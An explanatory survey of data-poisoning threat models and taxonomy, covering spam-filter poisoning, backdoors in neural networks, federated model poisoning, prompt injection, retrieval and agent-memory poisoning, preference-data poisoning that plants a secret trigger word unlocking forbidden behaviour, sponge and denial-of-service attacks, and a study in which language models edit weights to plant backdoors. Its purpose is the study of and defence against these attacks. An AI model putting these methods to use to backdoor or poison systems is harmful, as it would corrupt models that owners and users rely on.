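# Threat models and taxonomy of data poisoning attacks

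## Data poisoning and the parts of a threat model

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, changes or removes some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Data poisoning is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of how well learning systems withstand deliberate attacks.

Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens tagged as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Theoretical work on poisoning is older. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved how large a share of the examples an adversary must control to stop a learner from succeeding. *The security of machine learning*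 (Barreno, Nelson et al., 2010) calls this bound useful but notes that not every learning system fits the mathematical model behind it.

### How a model learns, and from whom

A supervised model learns from examples that come with answers. In a spam filter each example is an email, which the software turns into a row of numbers such as a count of each word, and the answer, or label, is either "spam" or "legitimate". Write the training set as D, with n examples (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n), where x is the email and y its label. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which together go by the name θ. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction: zero when it matches the label, more the further off it is. Training means searching for the θ that makes the total small:

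L(D, θ) = Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + λρ(θ)

The sum runs over all n examples. The term λρ(θ) penalises complicated models, which might otherwise memorise the examples without finding any pattern in them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

That sum doesn't include who supplied an example or how it was labeled, so a false label from a stranger is counted the same way as a true one from a careful employee. Training also relies on stationarity, the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who controls some of the data can easily break this assumption, and Barreno and colleagues consider the analysis of learning under those conditions the crux of the security problem.

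Many organisations train on data from outside sources they cannot vouch for because they lack the time and money to collect and label their own, as Cinà and colleagues note. Deep learning datasets are also too large to inspect in practice, according to Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. Spam filters need reports from users because spam keeps changing and the people who receive it are best placed to recognise it. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, wrote for Google that a user marking an email as spam is "key to this filtering process". Anyone who opens an account can send such a report. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users and that a new language model was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

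An imaginary mail provider retrains its spam filter every week on 100,000 messages. Its staff and automatic checks label 80,000 of them, and users label the other 20,000 by pressing "spam" or "not spam".

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used a similar setting for their experiments in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. An organisation trains one filter on everybody's incoming mail and retrains it regularly, for example weekly. They assumed that the attacker can get some of their own messages into the training set, and called this the contamination assumption. The assumption is easy to meet. If the organisation trains on all mail, the attacker only has to send an email. If people label the mail by hand, attack emails still enter the training set, labelled as spam because they are spam.

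### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let D now stand for the n clean examples and D_p for the m examples that the attacker controls. The trainer, whom the literature calls the victim, trains on the union D ∪ D_p without knowing which examples the attacker controls. The attacker's share is m/(n + m). If 500 of the week's 100,000 messages are poison, n is 99,500 and the share is 0.5%.

The attacker's problem is then:

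maximise A(θ*) over the permitted choices of D_p,

where θ* = argmin_θ L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

Here A is the attacker's objective, a number they want to be large, such as the fraction of a spammer's messages that the filter lets through. The lower line is the victim's ordinary training, where "argmin" means the θ at which the loss is smallest. The upper line is the attacker's search. The attacker cannot set θ directly, so they choose examples, work out which model the victim would get by training on them, and keep the examples whose model gives the largest A. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another.

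The union describes an attacker who adds examples. It also covers one who alters existing examples, if D contains only the examples the attacker left unchanged. Covering deletion requires a small extension that lets the attacker also choose which examples to remove from D.

Solving this formula takes a lot of computation, because every candidate D_p has its own θ* and a naive search would retrain the model for each one. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks avoided this by using classical models whose inner problem has an exact solution, and Mei and Zhu proved in 2015 that the two-level approach yields optimal attacks for simple models. Neural networks have no such solution. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated the inner problem with a limited number of training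 steps, then worked backwards through them to find how a small change in a poison example would change the attacker's objective. This was the first poisoning attack computed directly on a neural network. The formula is best read as a definition of the strongest possible attack, though most attackers will use cruder methods.

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that trains by counting, and the best attack on it can be worked out almost by hand. A word's raw spam score is the proportion of spam emails that contain it, divided by the sum of that proportion and the matching proportion for legitimate emails. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind and a word occurs in five legitimate emails and no spam. Adding 101 spam emails that all contain the word raises its score from 0 to about 0.95. If the same emails also contain a more common word, present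 in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. Since one word's score does not affect another's, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score, the best attack email contains every word the victim might receive.

Nelson and colleagues approximated this with emails containing an English dictionary. With 101 of these emails added to 10,000 clean ones, a share of 1%, they judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on. The 1% figure understates the amount of poison because each email was very long. At 204 emails, the poison held about seven times as many words as all the clean mail together.

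### What a threat model is for

The two-level problem does not specify the objective A, which choices of D_p are permitted, or how much of D and L the attacker can see. A threat model specifies all three. Barreno and colleagues define a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities".

A threat model lets a designer ask what would happen under an attack that nobody has tried yet. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, contrast this with the usual arms race, in which the attacker finds a hole, the designer patches it and the attacker looks for the next. They want designers to simulate plausible attacks before deployment and measure the damage. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot do this because they assume that training and test data come from the same source, and an attacker breaks that assumption.

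The meaning of a result also depends on the threat model. Suppose the mail provider counts at most ten reports from any one account. That may stop an attacker with 50 accounts but not one with 5,000, so whether the defence works depends on how many accounts the attacker has. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, which is common practice in computer security. This is useful for testing defences, because a defence that survives a strong attacker should survive a weaker one with the same aim. It is much less useful for testing attacks, because an attack that succeeds only for someone who knows everything about the victim is little evidence of what ordinary spammers can do.

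### Influence, specificity and security violation

The vocabulary goes back to a 2006 conference paper about network intrusion detection. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three axes. Influence is about what the attacker touches: a causative attack alters training through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or fools the finished model. Specificity runs from targeted, where the attacker cares about one input or a few, to indiscriminate, where a very general class of inputs will do. Security violation names the kind of harm. Four years later the same group applied the axes to spam:

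| | Integrity (spam gets in) | Availability (users lose legitimate mail) |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any of several spams | Train the filter to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise a chosen spam | Flood one inbox with bounces and angry replies |
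| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam | Flood any of several inboxes |

Data poisoning belongs in the causative rows. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, treat "causative" and "poisoning" as synonyms, and likewise "exploratory" and "evasion". Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a model without tampering with its training.

An integrity violation occurs when something hostile gets past the model while the system otherwise runs normally. An availability violation occurs when the system stops serving its legitimate users. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability violation as so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable, but in 2010 they tied the term mostly to false positives, such as legitimate mail that a filter blocks. Both definitions depend on what happens to the system, not on the attacker's motive. Nelson and colleagues,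 for example, count it as an availability attack when a spammer ruins a filter so that its owner switches it off and sees the spam.

The 2006 scheme did not cover theft of information. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier one, added it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). In a privacy violation, the attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information in its training data, such as whether a certain private email was among the 100,000. As late as 2022, Cinà and colleagues wrote that they knew of no poisoning attack that violates privacy, and they left the category out of their overview diagram.

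*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) still introduces attacks by Huang's three properties, but it links integrity to false positives, while Huang and colleagues link it to false negatives. The right term depends on whether "spam" or "legitimate" is the positive class, so a safer test for an integrity violation is whether something hostile got through.

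### Goal, capability, knowledge and strategy

Barreno and colleagues' 2010 threat model had two parts, the attacker's goals and capabilities, and it listed the attacker's knowledge under capabilities. Biggio and colleagues made knowledge a separate part and added a fourth, strategy. They assume a rational attacker, so the analyst does not choose the strategy freely but derives it as the best way to pursue the goal with the given knowledge and capabilities.

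Each part of the threat model has a place in the two-level problem. The goal is the objective A. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) credits Laskov and Kloft with suggesting that it be written as a function to maximise. The capability limits the choice of D_p by setting how many examples it may contain and which features or labels the attacker may alter. Knowledge determines whether the attacker can solve the problem as stated or must substitute guesses for D, the training algorithm and θ. The strategy is the resulting D_p.

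Cinà and colleagues adapted this framework to poisoning. Their version keeps the older axes, with violation and specificity under the attacker's goal and influence under capability. They add to the goal whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. They also add the test data to the attacker's knowledge, because some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance the exact input that the model should get wrong.

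Suppose a spammer attacks the weekly spam filter in order to advertise a fake pharmacy next week. The goal is an integrity violation, in which the filter passes the pharmacy messages but treats all other mail as before, so that nobody investigates. A is the fraction of the pharmacy messages that the filter passes. The spammer's capability comes from 500 accounts with the provider, each of which can file one report, so m = 500, or 0.5% of the training set and 2.5% of the messages that users label. The spammer cannot change the staff's labels, other people's mail or the training code.

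The spammer knows that the provider retrains weekly and counts user reports. The spammer cannot see the other 99,500 messages or θ, but can send test emails to their own accounts to see which folder the current filter puts them in. The strategy is to send early versions of the advertisement to the 500 accounts, mark every message "not spam" before the retraining, and launch the campaign afterwards.

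Without the accounts, an attacker can keep the same goal but must change strategy. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who first sends harmless messages built from the words of a planned advertisement. The advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart. The spammer then has to hope that the harmless version enters the training set as legitimate mail before the advertisement goes out.

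Drawing on work on Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) described in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spam groups tried to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein gives no figure for how far any of them moved the classifier.

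## How data poisoning relates to backdoors, model poisoning and evasion

The spammer with 500 accounts has other ways to get a pharmacy advertisement past the weekly filter. They could leave the training alone and misspell words until a message gets through, or bribe an engineer to change the filter's parameters. These attacks differ in what the attacker tampers with and when.

| Attack | What the attacker tampers with | When | Against the weekly spam filter |
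|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Before or during training | Mark 500 advertisements "not spam" before the retraining |
| Model poisoning | Parameters, updates to them, or training code | During training or after it | Have an insider edit the filter's parameters |
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | After deployment | Misspell "pharmacy" until the message passes |

These attacks differ in the access they need and in what they damage. A spammer who uses evasion needs only an email account but has to disguise every message. A filter trained on poisoned data lets undisguised messages through until the provider retrains it on clean data. A filter with edited parameters can also let them through, even if all its training data is clean.

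A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or sticker. The table has no row for backdoors because the term describes how the finished model behaves, not how it came to behave that way.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the standard early work on backdoors in neural networks, describes a user who pays an outside trainer to build a model and then checks its accuracy on the user's own data. A dishonest trainer's model must meet two conditions, neither of which involves training data. It must reach the accuracy the user expects, and it must give a different answer from an honestly trained model on any input with a secret property, called the trigger.

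Gu and colleagues poisoned training data in their experiments. They took images of handwritten digits, added copies with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label, and retrained the network. They did this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so an accuracy check on such images would not have exposed the attack. The network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of the images with the pixel. They then trained a traffic-sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

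Their trainer could also change the training settings or set parameters by hand, and Gu and colleagues did both. They adjusted the settings in some of the digit attacks to make training converge. In another test, a user retrained the American sign detector on Swedish signs, and its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues then multiplied the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20, which is model poisoning. Accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

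In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) explicitly treat planting a backdoor as an objective and poisoning as one method of reaching it. They found neurons that a trained network barely uses, adjusted the weights so that those neurons responded to the trigger, and connected them to the output the attacker wanted. This required no training and only a small sample of similar images. Across four image datasets, the backdoor worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by about three points or less. They also describe code poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training program so that even a clean dataset produces a backdoored model.

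Editing weights by hand takes expertise, but language models can now do some of it. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave general-purpose language models the weights of another network and a plain-language description of the desired backdoor. These models had no examples from the task and could not run the target network or compute gradients on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets: a small digit classifier, an image classifier and a small language model that sorted news articles. It changed only six parameters in the digit classifier. Four other language models succeeded on the digit classifier but not on all three targets.

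Wang and colleagues also compared two routes to the same backdoor. They started from a news classifier with 94.79% accuracy and wanted it to file any article containing a trigger word under Sports. Fine-tuning on poisoned articles and editing the weights with Astra both achieved this for every triggered test article. Fine-tuning left accuracy at 94.02%, while Astra changed 0.02% of the weights and left accuracy at 94.50%. A user who saw only the two models' answers would have trouble telling which one had learned from poisoned data. But weight editing requires write access to the model, which a spammer with email accounts doesn't have.

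Backdoors and data poisoning overlap, but neither category contains the other. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the training data, in which case searching that data for poison will not find it. Data poisoning can also do damage without creating a backdoor. For example, the dictionary emails that Nelson and colleagues used against SpamBayes had no trigger and made the filter useless.

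### Triggers and evasion

Evasion and backdoor attacks can both alter an input at test time, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign, but they differ in how the model was trained. Evasion exploits a weakness in a network trained without tampering, so the attacker has to search for a sticker pattern that happens to fool it. In a backdoor attack, the network has already learned to react to the attacker's sticker. Gu and colleagues point out that the attacker can therefore choose the sticker freely and pick one that nobody will notice.

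A backdoor attacker does not always need to control test data, because ordinary users can supply the trigger themselves, for example by naming a politician in a question to a chatbot. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity trigger" for attacks of this sort. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, states that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That is true when the attacker has to add the trigger, as with a sticker, but it is too strong as a general rule.

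### Model poisoning by a federated client

Model poisoning is easiest to compare with data poisoning in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train one model without handing over their data. Suppose the mail provider stops collecting messages and has 1,000 phones train the filter on their own inboxes. In each round the server sends out the current parameters θ, each phone computes an update δ from its own mail, and the server adds the average:

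θ_new = θ + (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_1000) / 1000

A spammer who only plants emails in one phone's inbox is poisoning data. The phone runs the normal program, so the spammer can cause only updates that the program would compute from some set of emails. A spammer who controls the program can send any list of numbers as an update, which is model poisoning. To move the filter by an amount v, they can send 1,000 times v, which cancels the division by 1,000 in the averaging step. A plausible inbox is unlikely to produce an update that large.

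*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of model update poisoning, so a defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against poisoned data. Being able to send arbitrary updates can help an attacker considerably. According to a survey, *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Bhagoji and colleagues showed in 2019 that one malicious client acting alone could make the shared model misclassify a chosen input with high confidence. Doing serious damage through data alone may require many clients, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), though each is easier to corrupt because the attacker only has to influence what data the client collects.

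Very large updates are also easy to spot. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that keep each number in an update, or the update's distance from honest updates, within a plausible range while still shifting the average in the wrong direction. A server that only discards outliers can miss these attacks.

### When poisoned data can do as much as false updates

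Many researchers considered arbitrary updates an unrealistic threat, since the machines involved in distributed training often belong to trusted parties. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, answered that under certain conditions an attacker can get the same result with data alone. ("Byzantine" is the usual word for participants who may behave in any way at all.)

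Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each client n ends up with a local model θ_n and a shared global model w ties the local models together. Training minimises

Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + c Σ ‖w − θ_n‖²

where D_n is the client's data, L_n measures how badly θ_n fits it, and c sets how strongly the global and local models pull on each other. In each round a client reports the gradient of its own pull on w, which is 2c(w − θ_n), and the server uses the reports to move w. A malicious client can report a false gradient instead.

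The theorem concerns an attacker who wants w to reach a target of their choosing. If they can bring it there by reporting false gradients that settle towards a fixed value, then they can also bring it as close as they like by submitting false data and doing every computation honestly. The converse holds too. The proof turns false gradients into data in two steps:

1. Once the false gradients settle at some value g, they match what a client would report if its local model were fixed at w − g/(2c). The attacker can therefore replace the whole series of false gradients with one false local model.
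2. The attacker then makes up many inputs and labels them with the false model. With enough such data, the system learns something very close to the false model as the attacker's local model, and w ends up where the attacker wanted it.

The second step depends on a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, after the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory. Under this property, any client who supplies enough consistent data will get their preferred model back, whatever the other clients submit. This is useful to honest users, but the attacker exploits it too. The theorem also assumes convex losses, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a constant learning rate. Linear and logistic regression meet the conditions.

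Deep neural networks generally don't have a single "preferred model" to recover, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the argument to a network where only the last layer is still being trained, but the attacker must then be able to construct inputs that produce chosen values inside the frozen layers.

They also tested the idea on handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and an attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with 9 labeled as 0. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images against the 60,000 honest ones. The poisoned images contained pixel values that no real image could have. An attack limited to valid pixel values worked equally well but needed far more images.

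The theorem does not specify how many poisoned examples an attacker needs or how large they must be. For linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but its size grows with the number of users until a basic outlier check could catch it. If the attacker sticks to examples of normal size, the number they need grows with the square of the number of users, so ten times as many users require a hundred times as many poisoned examples. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that their gradient attack failed when they replaced the squared distance in the formula with the plain distance, which limits any one client's influence on w.

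A later theoretical paper, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), finds that malicious clients can harm a model's performance on new data more by sending arbitrary updates than by poisoning their data. When f of n clients poison their data, the harm grows with f/(n − f), which is about 0.11 for 10 malicious clients out of 100. The gap between the two attacks is not merely a result of researchers testing weak data attacks. This finding is compatible with that of Farhadkhani and colleagues, who study where the global model can end up in a particular convex setting if the attacker can submit unlimited data. Outside those conditions, it's safer to assume that control of the updates gives an attacker more power than control of the data.

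### Where authors draw the line

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. Some use it only for tampering with data that a victim then trains on, while others include attacks in which the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Cinà and colleagues define data poisoning more broadly, to include attacks in which the attacker gains some control over the learning process, for example when the victim outsources training. They list backdoor attacks as one of three kinds of data poisoning, alongside indiscriminate and targeted attacks, so backdoors made by editing a model's weights fit poorly into their scheme.

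Whether *BadNets* counts as data poisoning depends on the definition. It does under Cinà and colleagues' definition. Fendley and colleagues cite it as an example of the narrow sense, in which the victim trains the model, but in Gu's threat model the attacker trains it and returns the parameters. Hong and colleagues describe it more exactly as a supply-chain attack that happened to use poisoned data, and they credit later researchers with turning it into an attack that works through data alone.

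A workable rule is to classify the attack by who trains the model. If the victim trains on the tampered data, the attack is data poisoning. If the attacker trains the model and hands it over, the victim has received a poisoned model, even if the attacker used poisoned data to make it.

### Hard cases

Several newer practices meet only part of the definition of data poisoning.

In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read while doing something else, such as summarising an inbox. This isn't data poisoning because the model's parameters stay the same. It is closer to evasion, but a third party supplies the hostile text and the model's own user is often the victim. The same web page could also end up in a later model's training data, which would make it a poisoning attack too if the attacker intended that.

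Many language-model systems look up relevant documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe two attacks on such systems: PoisonedRAG, which plants documents in the collection to control the answers to particular questions, and Phantom, which needs only one planted document. They classify both as indirect prompt injection. This fits better than data poisoning, despite the name "knowledge base poisoning", because the attacks don't change the model and deleting the planted documents ends them without retraining.

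Adding false documents to a language model's retrieval index can fairly be called data poisoning if we count the index as part of the system that learns. Some classical spam filters store labelled emails and classify each new message by its nearest neighbours among them, so adding a false entry to the store is data poisoning. A retrieval index looks much the same, but the stored emails are the filter's entire training, whereas a language model has already learned its behaviour elsewhere and reads the retrieved documents as input.

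**False entries in an agent's memory.** Some AI agents keep notes from one conversation to the next. In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains that prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, while a false memory may resurface weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. The delay resembles data poisoning, but the model's parameters do not change, so the attack is classified the same way as one on a retrieval index. If the developer later trains a model on the stored notes, the false entries become poisoned training data.

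**Tampered preference or reward data.** Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model on those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. A false preference works like a false label, so tampering with preferences is data poisoning, even though it affects the language model only through the reward model's scores. Vassilev and colleagues agree, and cite an attack that used such data to create a secret word that unlocked a model's forbidden behaviour on any request. Rewriting the code that calculates the reward is model poisoning.

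**A model trained on another model's corrupted outputs.** Suppose the mail provider uses an outside company's classifier to label its 80,000 staff-checked messages, and a spammer has tampered with that classifier by poisoning its data or editing its weights. Either way, the provider's training set now contains false labels. This is data poisoning if the spammer meant the errors to spread, and an accident otherwise. In the Swedish traffic sign example, by contrast, the user inherited the backdoor through the weights of a downloaded model.

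People can make the photographs they post "unlearnable" by adding faint noise that gives a neural network an easy shortcut to the right label. The network learns the noise instead of the faces and does badly on clean photographs. Technically this is data poisoning, because the owner changes training data to make a model trained on it perform worse, while the labels remain correct. It closely matches the noise-based availability attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe. However, the owner alters only their own pictures and may have no wish to damage a model that leaves them out. Classing this as an attack does not determine whether the owner or the company that collected the photographs is in the wrong.

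**Accidental contamination.** Users sometimes press "not spam" by mistake, and those reports have the same weight in training as a spammer's. Accidental errors are not data poisoning, because nobody chooses them to achieve a goal. A small amount of poison is so effective because an attacker does choose it for a goal. Vassilev and colleagues also leave failures without an attacker out of their taxonomy. They count what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a poisoning attack, which fits the users who set out to corrupt it but not any who were merely being rude. An investigator who finds 500 wrong labels in the weekly training set would therefore need to know who sent them, and preferably why, before calling them poison.

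## What the attacker wants

Two attackers with the same 500 accounts may choose different objectives A in the two-level problem. One may want the weekly filter to fail on everybody's mail, while another wants it to misclassify a single message and otherwise work perfectly. A test of overall accuracy would reveal the first attack but not the second, so a defender needs to decide which attacker goal to test for before choosing what to measure.

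### Availability attacks

An availability attack aims to make the model bad in general. Let V be a set of ordinary emails with correct labels, which the attacker collects as a sample of next week's mail. The attacker maximises

A(θ*) = Σ ℓ(f_θ*(x), y)

where the sum runs over the emails in V. Training minimises the same loss on D ∪ D_p, so the attacker has to choose D_p in such a way that a filter that fits its training data well does badly on other mail.

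For a real filter, this sum may miss some of what makes the service useless. SpamBayes gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and sorts it as legitimate (up to 0.15), unsure (up to 0.9) or spam. Nelson and colleagues consider marking legitimate mail "unsure" nearly as bad as marking it "spam", because the user then has to check it by hand. In their dictionary attack, the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, did more damage than an English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

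Nelson and colleagues then tried to repair the filter by resetting its two thresholds from the data. The filter stopped sending legitimate mail to the spam folder, which had been its most harmful mistake. But it labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, so it saved users very little work. An availability objective for a spam filter should therefore count the work left to users as well as the wrong labels.

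Counting words makes SpamBayes easy to analyse. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that has no such shortcut. A support vector machine draws the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible margin, and only training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect where the boundary runs. The attack looks for one extra point that does the most damage:

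1. Copy a training example from the class to be damaged and give it the other class's label.
2. Work out which small change to the example would most increase the loss on a validation set, and make that change.
3. Retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they describe, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Simply mislabelling an image did much less harm. The poisoned 7 had a straighter lower stroke, which made it look more like a 1.

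One image in 100 is 1%, which would be 1,000 messages for the weekly filter. The attacker in this experiment also knew the training data and the learning algorithm, so the result is a worst case for a small model and does not carry over easily to deep neural networks. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues point out that the availability attacks known to work on deep networks required altering a large fraction of the training set, and they considered it unclear whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

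### Slowing a model down

A model can also become unavailable while giving correct answers, if each answer takes too much time or energy. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, attacked the hardware savings that make large networks affordable. Many of a network's neurons output zero for any given input, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The attacker trains the network to minimise

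Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − μ Σ E(x, θ)

where the first sum covers all the training data and the second a small part of it. E is a smooth approximation of the number of neurons with a non-zero output, and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to wasting energy. The first sum keeps the model accurate, so a customer who checks only accuracy will accept it.

In the strongest case, a poisoned face-image classifier used 1.57 times as much energy as a clean one, according to a simulation of the chip. Its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%. On a standard set of small photographs, a smaller network used about 1.22 times as much energy and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

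Despite its name, sponge poisoning is model poisoning when attacks are classified by who trains the model. The attacker minimises the formula over θ directly, which requires control of at least some training updates. The attacker could not add the energy term by choosing data alone.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, slowed a language model by fine-tuning it to write very long answers. They noticed that models rarely write more than about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even when a user asks for more, and traced this limit to the longest answers in the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nine clean examples and one with an answer as long as the model can produce. When asked to repeat a word many times, the model wrote an average of 489 tokens before the attack and the maximum of 16,384 on all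 100 test prompts afterwards. Its scores on two sets of ordinary questions did not change, and the attack cost less than a dollar.

The attack poisoned one example in ten, so the result doesn't tell us how it would fare in a dataset of realistic size. The effect also depended on the kind of example, and a single very long article or program did not produce it. The attacker in this scenario orders the fine-tuning and then publishes the model, so a victim who never fine-tunes on outside data would be exposed to the attack only by downloading that model.

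### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack aims to change the output on one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not alter at test time. Call the chosen email x_t and the label that the attacker wants for it y_a. The attacker maximises

A(θ*) = −ℓ(f_θ*(x_t), y_a) − Σ ℓ(f_θ*(x), y)

where the sum again runs over V. Both terms have a minus sign because the attacker wants both losses to be small. The filter should give the chosen email the attacker's label and be right about everything else. An attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can drop the sum.

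A firm bidding for a contract may want the customer's spam filter to discard a competitor's bid. The firm can send the customer spam containing words likely to appear in that bid, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. When the filter trains on these messages as spam, it raises the spam scores of those words. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack on SpamBayes and called it a focused attack.

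The experiment used a mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The paper lists 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

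Partial guesses work because, after the attack, the filter scores the words the attacker guessed much higher and the words the attacker missed only slightly lower. This matters for defining the attacker's goal, since few attackers know a future message word for word. Cinà and colleagues distinguish attacks designed for one exact input from attacks designed on similar examples in the hope that they will work on an input the attacker has not seen. An image attack designed for one photograph of a stop sign may fail on the next photograph of the same sign.

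Targeted attacks are also harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter noticeably worse on a sample of existing mail. It caught every dictionary email without flagging any ordinary spam, but it could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because the focused emails make the filter misclassify a message that has not arrived yet.

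Nelson and colleagues classify the focused attack as an availability violation because the customer loses legitimate mail, but Cinà and colleagues treat targeted poisoning as an integrity violation throughout because the system keeps working for its other users. Both descriptions make sense, but a targeted attack can deny someone a service, as the competitor's lost bid shows.

### Subpopulation attacks

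Many attackers would care about a kind of input and could not name a single one in advance. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave this goal a definition. A subpopulation is a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance. The attacker picks it with a filter function F, which gives 1 for an input in the group and 0 for any other input. Two numbers then measure the attack on data that the attacker has not seen:

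- **Target damage** is the increase in the error rate where F(x) = 1.
- **Collateral damage** is the increase in the error rate where F(x) = 0.

The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage, so A can be target damage minus collateral damage. The attack is targeted if F selects a single input and an availability attack if F selects every input. Subpopulation attacks lie between these extremes. They don't require the attacker to know the exact input, as a targeted attack does, or to cause a noticeable drop in overall accuracy, as an availability attack does.

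For the weekly filter, the group could be legitimate mail in Portuguese. If the training set contains 400 such messages, a spammer who uses 500 accounts to report Portuguese mail as spam controls only 0.5% of the training set but contributes more Portuguese examples than honest users do.

Jagielski and colleagues define the target group in two ways. **FeatureMatch** uses a known attribute, such as the language of an email or the age and race of a person in a photograph. **ClusterMatch** needs no such attributes. The attacker trains their own network on similar data and clusters examples by their representations in its last layers, usually into 100 groups. The attacker then picks a group, adds examples from it that all have the same wrong label, and relies on the group being distinct to limit the effect on other inputs.

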